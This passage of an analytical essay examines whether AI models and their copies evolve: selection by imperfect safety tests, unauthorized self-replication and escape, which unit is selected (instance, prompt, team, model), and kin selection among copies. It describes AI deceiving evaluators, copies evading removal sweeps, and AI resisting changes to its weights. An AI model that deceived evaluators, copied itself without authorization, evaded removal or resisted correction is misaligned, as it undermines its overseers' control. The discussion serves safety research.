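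Boudry quotes an objection from Müller and colleagues that nobody centrally controls AI models whose weights are public, since hobbyists, customers and competitors can all copy and modify them. Even if the original developer selects for docility, other platforms may select for holding people's attention or evading filters, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different aims produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds, and differing aims should also make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish in the same way.

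The selection is therefore not blind, but people can control reproduction without controlling the traits that result. Darwin described this as "unconscious selection", in which breeders gradually change a breed by keeping the animals they like best. In the market experiment, researchers chose all the rules, yet accuracy collapsed in the market that charged only for tokens. Differences in breeders' aims offer little protection if one trait helps with most of those aims. For example, an agent that makes its work look better than it is might please a hobbyist, a company and a criminal.

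Müller and colleagues also argue that AI differs from livestock in what people select for. Breeders mostly changed traits, such as milk yield, that didn't affect their control of the animals. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about their work from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selecting AI for intelligence will make it more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. This is a good counterexample to the idea that ability alone creates a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about agents that have tools and are valuable because they can work unsupervised, since a chess program can only choose moves.

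Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry agrees in *What Does AI Want?*, but notes that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That precedent is not entirely reassuring, since Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that breeding potatoes often reactivated dormant genes and made the potatoes poisonous.

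Running many copies makes rare failures more serious. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks. It would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. If a company then ran a thousand copies and each did 100 tasks, it should expect about ten disasters. Every copy has any flaw that is in the weights, so replacing a failed instance with another would not help.

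### Does deception need a motive?

Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive people, and that this deception could give them leverage over humans whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks these systems only appear to deceive. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't intend to deceive, but the genes for those markings become more common if predators fall for them. By contrast, Boudry argues, a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. It produces deceptive text because it learned from human writing, which is also why it can declare its undying love.

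During training, however, an answer that misleads the program or person scoring it can earn a high reward, and the update then makes similar answers more probable in every copy. The tendency to mislead becomes more common because it worked, which is the sort of feedback that Boudry finds missing. The update strengthens a tendency in the weights but does not benefit the instance that gave the answer.

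Developers also select against deception, and Boudry expects this to keep it in check. But they can only select against deception they detect. Two mathematical models published in April 2026 describe what happens when the tests are imperfect.

### Selection by imperfect tests

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of AI models, each represented as a set of "beliefs". Each belief had a numerical score on a safety test and a numerical true value to the world. A belief counted as deceptive if it scored well but did harm. Models with higher average test scores left more descendants, which in the simplest version were exact copies.

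The quality of the test is the correlation ρ between the two numbers. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the share of beliefs that are deceptive before selection starts is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is 25% with a useless test (ρ = 0), about 10% with a good one (ρ = 0.8) and zero with a perfect one. Selection with the useless test raised the average share to 35%, because it favoured beliefs that scored well regardless of the harm they did. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained. Even at a correlation of 0.8, some deceptive beliefs spread to the whole population, and the outcome varied from run to run. Stricter selection made the simplest populations settle sooner but hardly changed their final share of deceptive beliefs.

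A harmful belief can spread even if it would fail the test on its own, because a model passes on its beliefs as a set, and the set may include several good ones. In the same way, a useless instruction can spread because it shares a prompt with useful advice.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, one mostly beneficial, one mostly neutral and one mostly deceptive. When 10% came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive, which Eicher calls troubling. But the 32% includes deceptive beliefs from any cluster, so it can't be compared directly with the 10%. Some beliefs from the neutral cluster would also have scored well while doing slight harm, so more than 10% were probably deceptive from the start.

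Eicher also tested ways to reduce deception. Improving the test during the simulation lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the models' scores. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs reduced the population's true value when done by itself. Combining both measures with mutation worked best, lowering the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value while leaving test scores about the same. The simulation supports the general point that harmful traits can still pass a good test. Its percentages don't transfer to real models, whose tendencies interact and have no numerical true value.

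*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AI programs that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, which is the program's fitness, but they do not control what it designs. Fitness does not always rise under these conditions. In the three-answer example, the average reward rose at a rate equal to its variance, and Ronald Fisher proved a similar result for organisms in 1930, but that result requires offspring to be like their parents. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, fitness falls forever, because there are no better programs to select.

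Long-term success in Harris's model depends on a lineage's average growth over many generations. Suppose one lineage doubles every generation, while another alternately triples and stays the same size. After ten generations, the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second only 243-fold. The second grew faster in half of those generations, so looking at a single generation could easily lead someone to pick the wrong lineage as the more successful one.

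Exact copying can prevent the decline. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest level the programs can reach if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever produces exact copies of itself. Exact copies cannot evolve by themselves, but here they preserve each improvement while other programs produce new designs.

This can preserve deception too. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of what it earns by being capable and what it earns by deceiving human evaluators:

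f = f_C + f_D

If the programs can reach at most 10 for capability and 2 for deception, the highest possible total is 12, which requires maximizing both. As the population's average fitness approaches 12, its average capability must approach 10 and its average deception 2.

The proof assumes that a program can have any combination of the two traits and that the traits evolve independently. If deception took resources away from useful work, a program might not be able to maximize both. The result also requires that deceptive programs leave more descendants, so it doesn't apply if evaluators catch them often enough to reverse that advantage. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment. Programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tasks, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. This approach would be hard to use for work whose quality only people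 can judge.

### What if copies escaped?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. Many generations of blind selection could then make the systems selfish and hard to switch off, much as domestic animals become feral when people lose control of their breeding.

Müller and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that this is close. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting. In the other, AI systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting security flaws in host computers. Müller and colleagues say that this ability to self-replicate did not evolve, but that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

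Escaped copies of one model would also need a source of variation outside their weights, unless they learned to fine-tune themselves. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still behave much more like pets than like wolves, because they descend from animals that people bred. Escaped copies would similarly start with the norms they learned in training. Selection could not remove a norm from weights that all the copies shared, but it could favour prompts that weakened its effect.

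Efforts to remove such copies would also select among them. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria. Suppose each search removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a variant that hides better. If the variant starts as one copy in a thousand, it will make up half of the copies left after three searches. Because of this risk, the recommendation reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research is that human control over AI reproduction be centralized and complete.

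Boudry thinks escapes will probably happen at some point but doubts they would be catastrophic. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been competing for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Well-behaved AI could help hunt down the escaped copies. These precedents are less reassuring if the copies can plan. Boudry and Friederich argue that highly intelligent AI would direct its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. It might then avoid becoming selfish the way animals are, but it could also find ways round new defences much faster than a virus that changes at random.

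Ramsey and Tao (2026) deny that selfishness is the source of the danger. The rabies virus, an example that Müller and colleagues use for a different purpose, has no intelligence and no goals in the ordinary sense, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. Boudry likewise accepts that something can do great harm without intending to. An argument that AI will not become selfish therefore addresses only part of the danger, because copies that used up computing power or spread a harmful prompt could be dangerous whatever their motives.

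The two sides also differ over how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that caution also does harm, and blames it for air pollution deaths in countries that rejected nuclear power. But Boudry accepts that the worst risks may need special treatment and supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

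A ban on releasing such agents would not cover systems that evolve under partial human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system's capacity to evolve requires controls. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model. For copies of one model, most of that assessment would have to cover what instances save and pass on, and who decides which saved material later instances receive.

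## Which is the unit of selection: the instance, the prompt, the team or the model?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment, agents went bankrupt, rewritten prompts passed from survivors to newcomers, and the weights never changed. Either the agents or the prompts could be said to have evolved, and both descriptions fit the same events. Biologists and philosophers have faced the same problem with genes, organisms and groups for decades. For copies of a model, the question matters in practice because anyone who wants to control how a population evolves has to decide what to count and what to remove. For example, deleting an instance achieves little if the prompt that made it misbehave is still stored.

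### Four questions in one phrase

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd traces much of the confusion to the phrase "unit of selection". Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005, revised 2024), divides it into four questions: what passes on its structure, what succeeds or fails in the environment, what benefits in the long run, and what comes to have adaptations.

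Richard Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in the 1970s for genes and anything else that gives rise to copies. The philosopher David Hull narrowed it to an entity that passes on its structure directly. In the market, the replicators were the prompts, although the copies were inexact because a model rewrote each prompt. The weights were replicators too in Dawkins's sense, but they did not vary.

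Dawkins drew another distinction that is useful for software, between things that can be the ancestor of an endless line of copies and things that cannot. In an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the DNA in a chicken's egg can have such a line of copies, but the DNA in its wing cannot. Similarly, the prompt text in an operator's file can supply any number of future instances, while the text loaded into a running instance normally disappears when that instance ends. The same is true of the developer's stored weights and the copies in use on servers. Someone tracking how a population evolves would therefore watch the files more closely than the instances.

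Hull added the term "interactor" for whatever "interacts, as a cohesive whole, directly with its environment" in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. When a fast deer escapes a predator, the deer is the interactor and its genes are the replicators. In the market, the interactor was closer to an account, consisting of a prompt and a balance, than to a single instance. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so each answer was in effect the work of a fresh instance, but accounts succeeded or failed through the answers of a whole series of instances. In the market that fined errors, for example, an agent could not go bankrupt until it had given at least three wrong answers.

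For Dawkins, the long-term beneficiaries of evolution are the replicators. "Benefit" here means only that a line of copies continues. In most runs of the token market, the beneficiary was a single founder's prompt, but this does not settle what selection acted on. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009), one can describe selection at many different levels from the gene's point of view. Prompts could likewise be the long-term beneficiaries whether agents, teams or whole companies failed.

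The question about adaptations is harder because, as Lloyd notes, biologists use the word in two senses. Pollution made dark peppered moths more common, but dark moths had existed before. The beaks of Darwin's finches changed over many generations into shapes that no ancestor had. Some biologists call only the second kind of change an adaptation. The evolved prompts fall somewhere in between. "Silence is mandatory" probably goes beyond anything in the founders' prompts, but the average prompt in that market had gone through only two or three extra rewritings, so it had accumulated very little design. Okasha sets the further condition that an evolved entity's traits must contribute to a single overall goal for it to be treated as an agent. A team whose members had evolved to take credit for one another's work would not meet that condition.

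Lloyd thinks the most common mistake in these debates is to assume that an interactor must also have adaptations. If companies disbanded slow teams and kept fast ones, the teams would be interactors, but they would not necessarily have evolved any features for the good of the team.

Not everyone accepts that the phrase is ambiguous. Godfrey-Smith holds that the units are simply the members of whatever population is evolving, and Suárez and Lloyd's *Units of Selection* defends the separation of meanings against him. His textbook chapter *Individuals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2014) applies the same test to genes, organisms, groups and ideas, and the test closely follows Lewontin's conditions. For copies of a model, Godfrey-Smith's test is better for deciding whether teams or models can evolve at all, while Lloyd's questions are better for finding out why two people who watched the same experiment describe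 it differently.

### Darwinian by degrees

Godfrey-Smith (2009) argues in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that populations can be more or less Darwinian, and that reproduction has no sharp boundary with growth and other processes, so his test does not always give a yes or a no. Dennett's (2011) review explains the measures the book uses.

Fidelity of heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is too low, copying mistakes destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them. Another measure is how much differences in reproduction depend on members' own characteristics rather than their circumstances. If they depend only on circumstances, the population drifts. Godfrey-Smith also considers how much variation there is, whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success, and whether one member's reproduction reduces another's. The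 market had twenty places, so a prompt could spread only by displacing others. A company with spare computing power could start more instances from one prompt without shutting down instances of other prompts, so competition would be weaker.

Godfrey-Smith calls viruses and genes "scaffolded" reproducers because they depend on outside machinery to copy them. A virus, for example, needs a cell, which contains its own machinery for reproducing. Prompts and weight files are scaffolded too, since they depend on computers and usually on people. They can still evolve, as viruses do.

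A parent prompt can reproduce without contributing physical material to its copies. The philosopher James Griesemer requires such a contribution for reproduction, but Godfrey-Smith objects that this would exclude retroviruses such as HIV, which clearly evolve even though the infected cell builds every part of the new virus. A harder case is the prion, a misfolded protein that makes existing proteins misfold in the same way. Godfrey-Smith doubts that this is reproduction, because the prion reshapes something that was already there. Starting a new instance from an old prompt resembles retroviral reproduction. An agent that persuades a running instance to use its preferred letter, as in the naming game, is more like a prion, because the letter spreads without any instance gaining a descendant.

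For collectives, such as a body made of cells, Godfrey-Smith asks three more questions and scores each answer 0, 1/2 or 1:

- Does each new collective pass through a bottleneck, such as a single fertilized egg? A small change at that stage can affect everything that grows from it.
- Is there a germ line, meaning that only some of the parts can give rise to a new collective?
- How integrated is the collective? In an integrated one, the parts divide up the work and depend on one another.

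Humans score high on all three, and a buffalo herd scores low. An oak has much less of a germ line than a human, because every branch can produce acorns. An aspen that sends up new trunks from its roots has a wider bottleneck than an oak, because each trunk starts from more than one cell.

### One giant dandelion?

Biologists have long had to count organisms that are copies of one another. Hundreds or thousands of seemingly separate aspen trees can be trunks growing from one root system. The best-known grove, Pando in Utah, has around 47,000 trunks. In terms introduced by the botanist John Harper, each trunk is a "ramet" and the whole grove is one "genet", or genetic individual. Ramets don't have to stay connected. Every Red Delicious apple tree comes, through cuttings, from one tree that grew in Iowa.

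In 1977 the ecologist Daniel Janzen extended this reasoning to organisms that clone themselves. Dandelions produce seeds without sex, so each seed is a clone of its parent, and aphids reproduce by cloning for part of their life cycle. Janzen proposed that all the dandelions descended from one fertilization are parts of a single scattered individual, "a very large tree with no investment in trunk". The idea seems less strange if we consider how other plants are connected. A visible trunk joins an oak's branches, hidden roots join an aspen's stems, and a thin, easily broken runner joins strawberry plants. If the thickness and visibility of the connection don't affect how we count individuals, perhaps its absence doesn't either.

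On this view, starting a thousand instances of a model makes one individual grow without producing any offspring. That fits Hintze's conclusion that a model which copies its own weight file replicates without evolving.

Godfrey-Smith raises two objections to Janzen's view, which do not apply equally well to software. One is that clones are never quite identical. He estimates that two cells in a human body, each 40 divisions from their common ancestor, would differ by about 144 mutations. Two instances that load the same weight file normally have identical weights, so Janzen's view fits a model's weights better than it fits a dandelion.

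The other objection is that the view would rule out natural selection among bacteria. Suppose one strain in a dish tolerates a toxin and another does not. If dividing without mutating is only growth, then the bacteria are not reproducing, and the spread of the tolerant strain is not natural selection. This objection applies to AI copies too, because counting all twenty agents in the market as one individual would turn the takeover by a single founder's prompts into the growth of one of its parts. Godfrey-Smith says of strawberries that if ramets vary, differ in how many new ramets they produce and pass on their quirks, then they can evolve. Prompts are quirks of this kind, so it makes sense to count a model's copies as one individual when asking how its weights evolve, and as separate individuals when asking how its prompts evolve.

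An instance can also combine lineages with different histories. Pinot meunier, a grape used in champagne, has a mutation in the outermost layer of its growing tips but not in the layers beneath. Growers have propagated it from cuttings for centuries, which keeps the layers separate. An outer cell of a vine in France is therefore more closely related to the outer cells of a vine in New Zealand than to the inner cells next to it. An instance similarly combines weights from one source, a prompt from another and perhaps memory files from a third. Two agents running on rival companies' models may have prompts that descend from the same original, so no single family tree can represent the ancestry of both their weights and their prompts.

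### Five candidates

The table applies Godfrey-Smith's measures to five things that might evolve. He devised the measures for living things and did not score any software, so the scores here are rough judgements. The last three measures apply only to collectives, not to an instance or a prompt.

| Candidate | Faithful heredity | Success depends on own traits | Bottleneck | Germ line | Integration | Closest living case |
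|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single instance | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | Leaf or body cell |
| Prompt or persona | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | Gene or virus |
| Persistent team | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Colony of sea anemones |
| Model version | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Dandelion clone |
| Family of models | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Species |

An ordinary instance starts from a set-up that someone else wrote, does its work and ends without offspring. Whether anything of it survives depends mostly on where the operator put it. The lead agent on the Fermat team owed its influence to its instructions, and any other copy would have served as well in that role. Dennett makes the same point about the cells of the body. They vary and reproduce, but a cell's location determines whether it can have descendants in the next generation. Godfrey-Smith calls such cells partly "de-Darwinized". They can still evolve,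 but any advantage one cell gains over another has little long-term effect outside the germ line.

One could treat instances as organisms because an instance has offspring if an operator saves its history and starts others from it. But most plants can also produce new plants from a bud or a cutting, so an instance may be more like part of a plant. An instance whose work leaves nothing for later instances to read is like a leaf. One that can write to persistent memory, or whose history the operator may save, is like a bud. The two can have the same weights and task and differ only in their permissions.

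An instance can still be an interactor. Godfrey-Smith discusses animals that depend on microbes they pick up from their surroundings. The animal and the microbes each have their own descendants, but the combination has none, because it forms anew in every generation. Suárez and Lloyd call such combinations "reconstitutors" and give the example of vampire bats, which depend on their microbes to live on blood. An instance also forms anew each time, from weights, a prompt, tools and files.

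Prompts are the strongest candidate, since computers can copy them exactly and nothing else distinguished the agents in the market. It is less clear how much of a prompt counts as one unit. Geneticists have long debated a similar question, how much of the genome makes up one replicator. Neighbouring genes that are nearly always inherited together do not behave as separate units. By the same reasoning, the unit is the whole prompt where operators copy whole prompts, and the single instruction where they cut and paste lines. A persona is a weaker candidate than the text that produces it, because similar personas can appear independently in copies of one model.

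Carlini's compiler team was partly integrated, because its members relied on shared files, but it produced no other teams. Replacing members is not reproduction, just as a human body does not reproduce by replacing its skin. If an operator copied the files to start a second team, the new team would resemble the first. But there would be no bottleneck, because the new team would begin with everything the first had accumulated, and no germ line, because any member could have written any part of it. Some sea anemones live in comparable colonies, with a partial division of labour and members that interact only with their neighbours.

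A model version gets the highest possible score for its bottleneck, because every instance loads the same file and anyone who fine-tunes the model starts from that file too. It also scores well for its germ line, because what happens to a running instance does not alter the file, although training on the instances' output would blur this. But instances that serve unrelated customers do nothing for one another, so a model version has no more of a body than Janzen's dandelion. Model versions can evolve where many people fine-tune and share their own. How many descendants a version leaves will depend on its price and its owner's decisions as well as on its traits.

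Families of models, such as the successive versions of Claude, are hard to treat as units of selection because they multiply little. Godfrey-Smith observes that a caterpillar becomes only one butterfly, and that in a population where each member has at most one successor, some can do better than others only if the rest disappear. The same is true of models when a company retires each one as it introduces the next. A family can also have offshoots, as when another developer builds a new line of models on a released one, but there are so few families that chance would play a large part in which survived.

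### Why AI individuality has several answers

The scores differ so much because properties that go together in animals can occur separately in AI, as the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues in his 2025 essay *The Pando Problem*. When we say that Reinhold Messner reached the summit of Everest, nobody asks whether his body, his mind or his ambition got there, because all three refer to the same person. Pando, an aspen grove, could be counted as many individuals, because one trunk can be cut down without harming the others, or as one, because the trunks share their roots and genes. Kulveit thinks that human assumptions about individuality lead people to expect one AI system to be more consistent than it is, and to overlook how systems with the same training might act together without communicating.

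*The Artificial Self* (2026) lists six things that people, or an AI itself, might mean by "the AI": the weights, a persona, a single conversation, a model together with its tools and memory, a succession of models, and all the instances running at once. An AI that identified with its weights might try to prevent changes to them, and one that identified with its persona might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. In the paper's experiments, telling a model which of these it was could change its actions as much as giving it different goals.

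The thing an AI identifies with need not be the unit that selection acts on. A model might identify with its weights while selection acted only on its prompts. A self-image is better seen as a trait than as a unit of selection, and *The Artificial Self* describes several pressures that could favour one self-image over another. For instance, customers and courts may prefer systems that resemble a single person because they are easier to understand. The paper adds that what spreads may be narrower than a persona, such as a persuasive turn of phrase or a way of expressing uncertainty.

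The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* lists, from an engineering perspective, what two AI actions might have in common. They might come from the same weights, or from different weights that started from the same initial training. They might share a context, internal activity, a memory bank, a reward, or a kind of role during training. These can vary independently. If one model plays red, blue and green in a game, and the training program rewards each colour separately, the three players have the same weights but different incentives.

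Of these, shared weights and shared memory matter most for inheritance, and shared reward matters most for selection. The post describes two instances that solve different parts of a mathematics problem and receive a reward only if they succeed together. Their joint result determines how training changes the weights, so the pair is an interactor in Hull's sense, even though neither instance has offspring. Developers can therefore make training act on pairs or teams just by changing how they calculate the reward.

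Philosophers interested in AI welfare count selves in another way. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) defines a self by its present memories, beliefs and goals and the part they play in its behaviour, whatever their history. Two systems with the same contents would be the same self, though each would be a separate candidate for moral concern. This definition would not work for evolution, which depends on history, because it would treat two identical prompts as the same even if different people wrote them independently and the prompts were therefore unrelated.

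### What would turn a team into an individual?

Single cells once lived independently, and some of their descendants now live only as parts of animals and plants. Biologists call such changes major transitions in individuality. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) distinguishes transitions that unite relatives, as in the origin of multicellular life, from those that unite unrelated partners, as when one microbe began living inside another and became the mitochondrion. Unrelated partners have to align their reproductive interests, while relatives mainly need a life cycle, a regular way for the collective to produce new collectives.

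A team of copies resembles the first kind, so the main thing it lacks is a life cycle. Rainey describes current language models as "persistence without descent", because developers keep retraining and updating them and the models do not reproduce independently. This fits a company's main model fairly well, since that model has one successor at a time. It fits less well when thousands of people fine-tune a released model, and it does not cover prompts.

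To become evolving individuals, teams would each have to found more than one new team. Each new team would have to resemble its parent team more than it resembled other teams. Some teams would also have to leave more successors than others because of how they worked as teams, not just because they contained a few good prompts. The members would not have to want any of this. Rainey notes that reproduction can at first depend on outside arrangements. For example, an operator could close the least productive team every month and start a replacement with the most productive team's handbook.

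A bottleneck would make the new unit more distinct. Suppose that one of a team's 16 members keeps notes that recommend skipping a safety check. If the operator copies all the notes, every new team starts with one member in 16 with this shortcut. If each new team instead gets the notes of one randomly chosen member, on average 15 teams in 16 start without the shortcut, and in the remaining one every member has it. This turns variation within teams into variation between them, which selection among teams can act on. With a germ line, where only one member could write the handbook, the others would be much like body cells, because they could no longer pass their own habits to new teams.

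Legal changes could have a similar effect. The law article *How to Count AIs* proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that people own and AIs run, and which could hold property and make contracts. The article predicts that incentives and selection would turn these corporations into lasting entities with coherent goals. A group of AIs organized this way would be persistent and integrated, but it would still not be a reproducing individual unless it founded other corporations that resembled it.

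Rainey focuses mainly on combinations of people and AI, and considers businesses a possible route to an evolutionary transition. Businesses already vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a portable AI system contained all of a firm's routines, training methods and decision-making, someone could copy it to a new site and recruit new staff around it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the firms that produced the most successful copies. In every known transition, the parts lost some independence, and Rainey warns that people could become subordinate, as mitochondria did.

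That scenario is speculative, and no experiment has produced a lineage of AI teams that reproduce as teams. Cells that have lost their independence to a body can also regain it. Rainey describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that pass from one animal to another and have evolved as separate lineages for many generations. The nearest equivalent among copies would be an instance that saved its own history and arranged for new instances to start from it, outside its original team.

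## Does being identical make copies cooperate?

Most cells in an animal's body work for the body and die without leaving descendants outside it. Cancers that spread from one animal to another are rare exceptions. Biologists explain the cells' cooperation by kinship. The cells are clones, so a cell that helps the body breed also helps pass on its own genes. Copies of one AI model are even more alike than the cells of a body, but this doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate, because kinship in this sense depends on where individuals differ and not on how much they share.

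### The argument from kinship

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that natural selection favours helping a relative if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so selection favors helping a sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. In a clone, r is 1, so selection favors any sacrifice in which the others gain more than the helper loses.

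Some aphids make such sacrifices. *Pemphigus spyrothecae* lives in galls, hollow growths on a plant. According to *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid*, soldiers gather around the opening and do most of the defending, cleaning and repair, while the aphids with the best breeding prospects stay in the safest part. In some other species, only the youngest aphids become soldiers. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* suggests this is because the youngest have the smallest reproductive value, which makes c small.

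In the wasp *Copidosoma floridanum*, one embryo divides into many identical larvae, and female soldier larvae kill many of the males. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* concludes that the killing benefits even the victims in evolutionary terms, because their surviving clones do better. An instance that an operator deletes to make room for another copy may seem to be in the same position.

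### Relatedness depends on differences

Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance an individual's partner is to carry the same variant of the trait in question, not the proportion of genes or weights the two share. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* derives the rule from the Price equation, and the same derivation works for prompts.

Suppose that each copy works with one partner. Let p be 1 if a copy's prompt contains an instruction to help and 0 if it does not, and let p′ be the same number for its partner. If a copy leaves w₀ descendants when nobody helps, then

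w = w₀ − cp + bp′

If prompts pass on unchanged, only the covariance term of the Price equation matters:

Cov(w, p) = b Cov(p′, p) − c Var(p) = (rb − c) Var(p)

where r = Cov(p′, p) / Var(p), and Var(p) is the variance of p. If every copy has the same p, the variance is zero, r is zero divided by zero, and selection changes nothing.

Suppose w₀ = 1, c = 1 and b = 2. Two helpers paired together leave two descendants each, and two non-helpers leave one each. In a mixed pair, the helper leaves none and its partner leaves three. The table shows one generation in a large population of copies with identical weights.

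| Source of helping | r | Descendants per helper | Descendants per non-helper | Share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights make every copy help | Undefined | 2 | – | 100% → 100% |
| Half the prompts say to help, with partners paired at random | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% → 33% |
| Same prompts, with half the pairs matched by prompt and the rest random | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% → 50% |
| Same prompts, with every pair matched by prompt | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% → 67% |

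The copies in the second row share billions of weights, but helping declines as fast as it would among strangers. A helper's partner is no more likely than any other copy to carry the helping instruction, so r is zero. In the first row, every copy benefits from the norm, but none leaves more descendants than another because of it, so selection among them neither spreads nor protects the norm. If an operator writes a prompt that switches helping off in one copy, that copy leaves three descendants while most others leave two. With random pairing, the prompt will spread even though the helpful norm remains in every copy's weights.

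Unlike the copies in the first row, cells and aphids exist alongside other bodies and other clones. Every member of one clone can carry a gene for helping that another clone lacks, so helping a clone-mate favours that gene over its rivals. This effect weakens when clones mix. Different aphid clones often share a plant, and *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* notes that mixing can hinder the evolution of soldiers.

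Of 12 explicit tests of Hamilton's rule, four appeared to contradict it. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* suggests that a likely reason is that researchers estimated relatedness from genes that had nothing to do with cooperation. Calling two AI instances perfectly related because their weights match would be a similar mistake. Similar behaviour is no better evidence of relatedness. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* excludes similarity caused by a shared environment from the calculation, and the shared weights are part of a prompt's environment.

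Kin selection could still favour a prompt that makes copies help their teammates if its carriers worked mostly with one another. Suppose that 15 copies in a large population carry such a prompt, which is rare. Twelve work in teams where everyone has it, two share a team of six, and one is the only carrier in another team of six. *Clonality and non-linearity drive facultative-cooperation allele diversity* calculates relatedness, r, by counting each individual as part of its own group. By that method, r is (12 × 1 + 2 × 2/6 + 1 × 1/6) / 15, or about 0.86. An operator who gives each team its own prompt creates this kind of relatedness without intending to.

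Carriers could also find one another. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that Hamilton's rule covers "greenbeard" traits, where r is positive for reasons other than ordinary kinship. For example, a prompt might tell an agent to sign its messages with a certain phrase and to help anyone who does the same. Relatedness at the level of weights also becomes meaningful when instances of different models mix, because the weights then vary.

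When copies of one model cooperate because of their weights, that cooperation is a product of training. Kin selection does not maintain it, and if the developer's next update weakened it in every copy, selection among those copies would not restore it.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman (2010) made a similar prediction, but based it on productivity and competition. His paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. He expects them to form superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

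The argument starts with the gains from deleting and recopying emulations. People work much better at some times than at others. An owner could save an emulation at its peak, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. An emulation that cared about its own survival would object to being deleted, but a member of a superorganism would not.

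Resetting would also stop values from drifting. The owner could test a saved emulation thoroughly to learn its loyalties, and every copy would start with the same ones. If each copy worked only briefly before a fresh one replaced it, experience would have little time to change those loyalties. Shulman imagines billions of copies of a single trusted mind staffing an army or a police force.

This requires minds that accept deletion, and Shulman thinks some people already have suitable views. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. An emulation that agreed might consider being replaced by a copy saved last night no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

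Finally, competition would spread superorganisms. Owners would make more copies until wages fell to the cost of running them. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let superorganisms outbid other emulations for computing power. A country that banned superorganisms would risk falling behind one that allowed them, so Shulman expects superorganisms to predominate unless a global authority prevents it.

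### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values help less than Shulman supposes and have bigger drawbacks. Minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. Successful organisations enforce loyalty within a team or a firm much more than across a nation, which suggests that loyalty gets harder to maintain as groups grow. Constantly resetting copies also reduces innovation. Copies that specialise in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning into one mind.

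Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains anyway. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Superorganisms would need property rights to deal with outsiders, and extending those rights to their own members would take little extra effort. He concedes that the workers in one occupation might all be copies of the same highly trained emulation and would coordinate a bit better as a result, but he doesn't think shared values would let them coordinate without such arrangements.

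*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future in which all the emulations copied from one person form a clan, which they trust more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Clans handle finance, liability and wage negotiations, and they discourage their members from arguing or competing with each other. Copies called "spurs" do most of the work. They start when a working day begins and end or retire by its close. Emulations see the end of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

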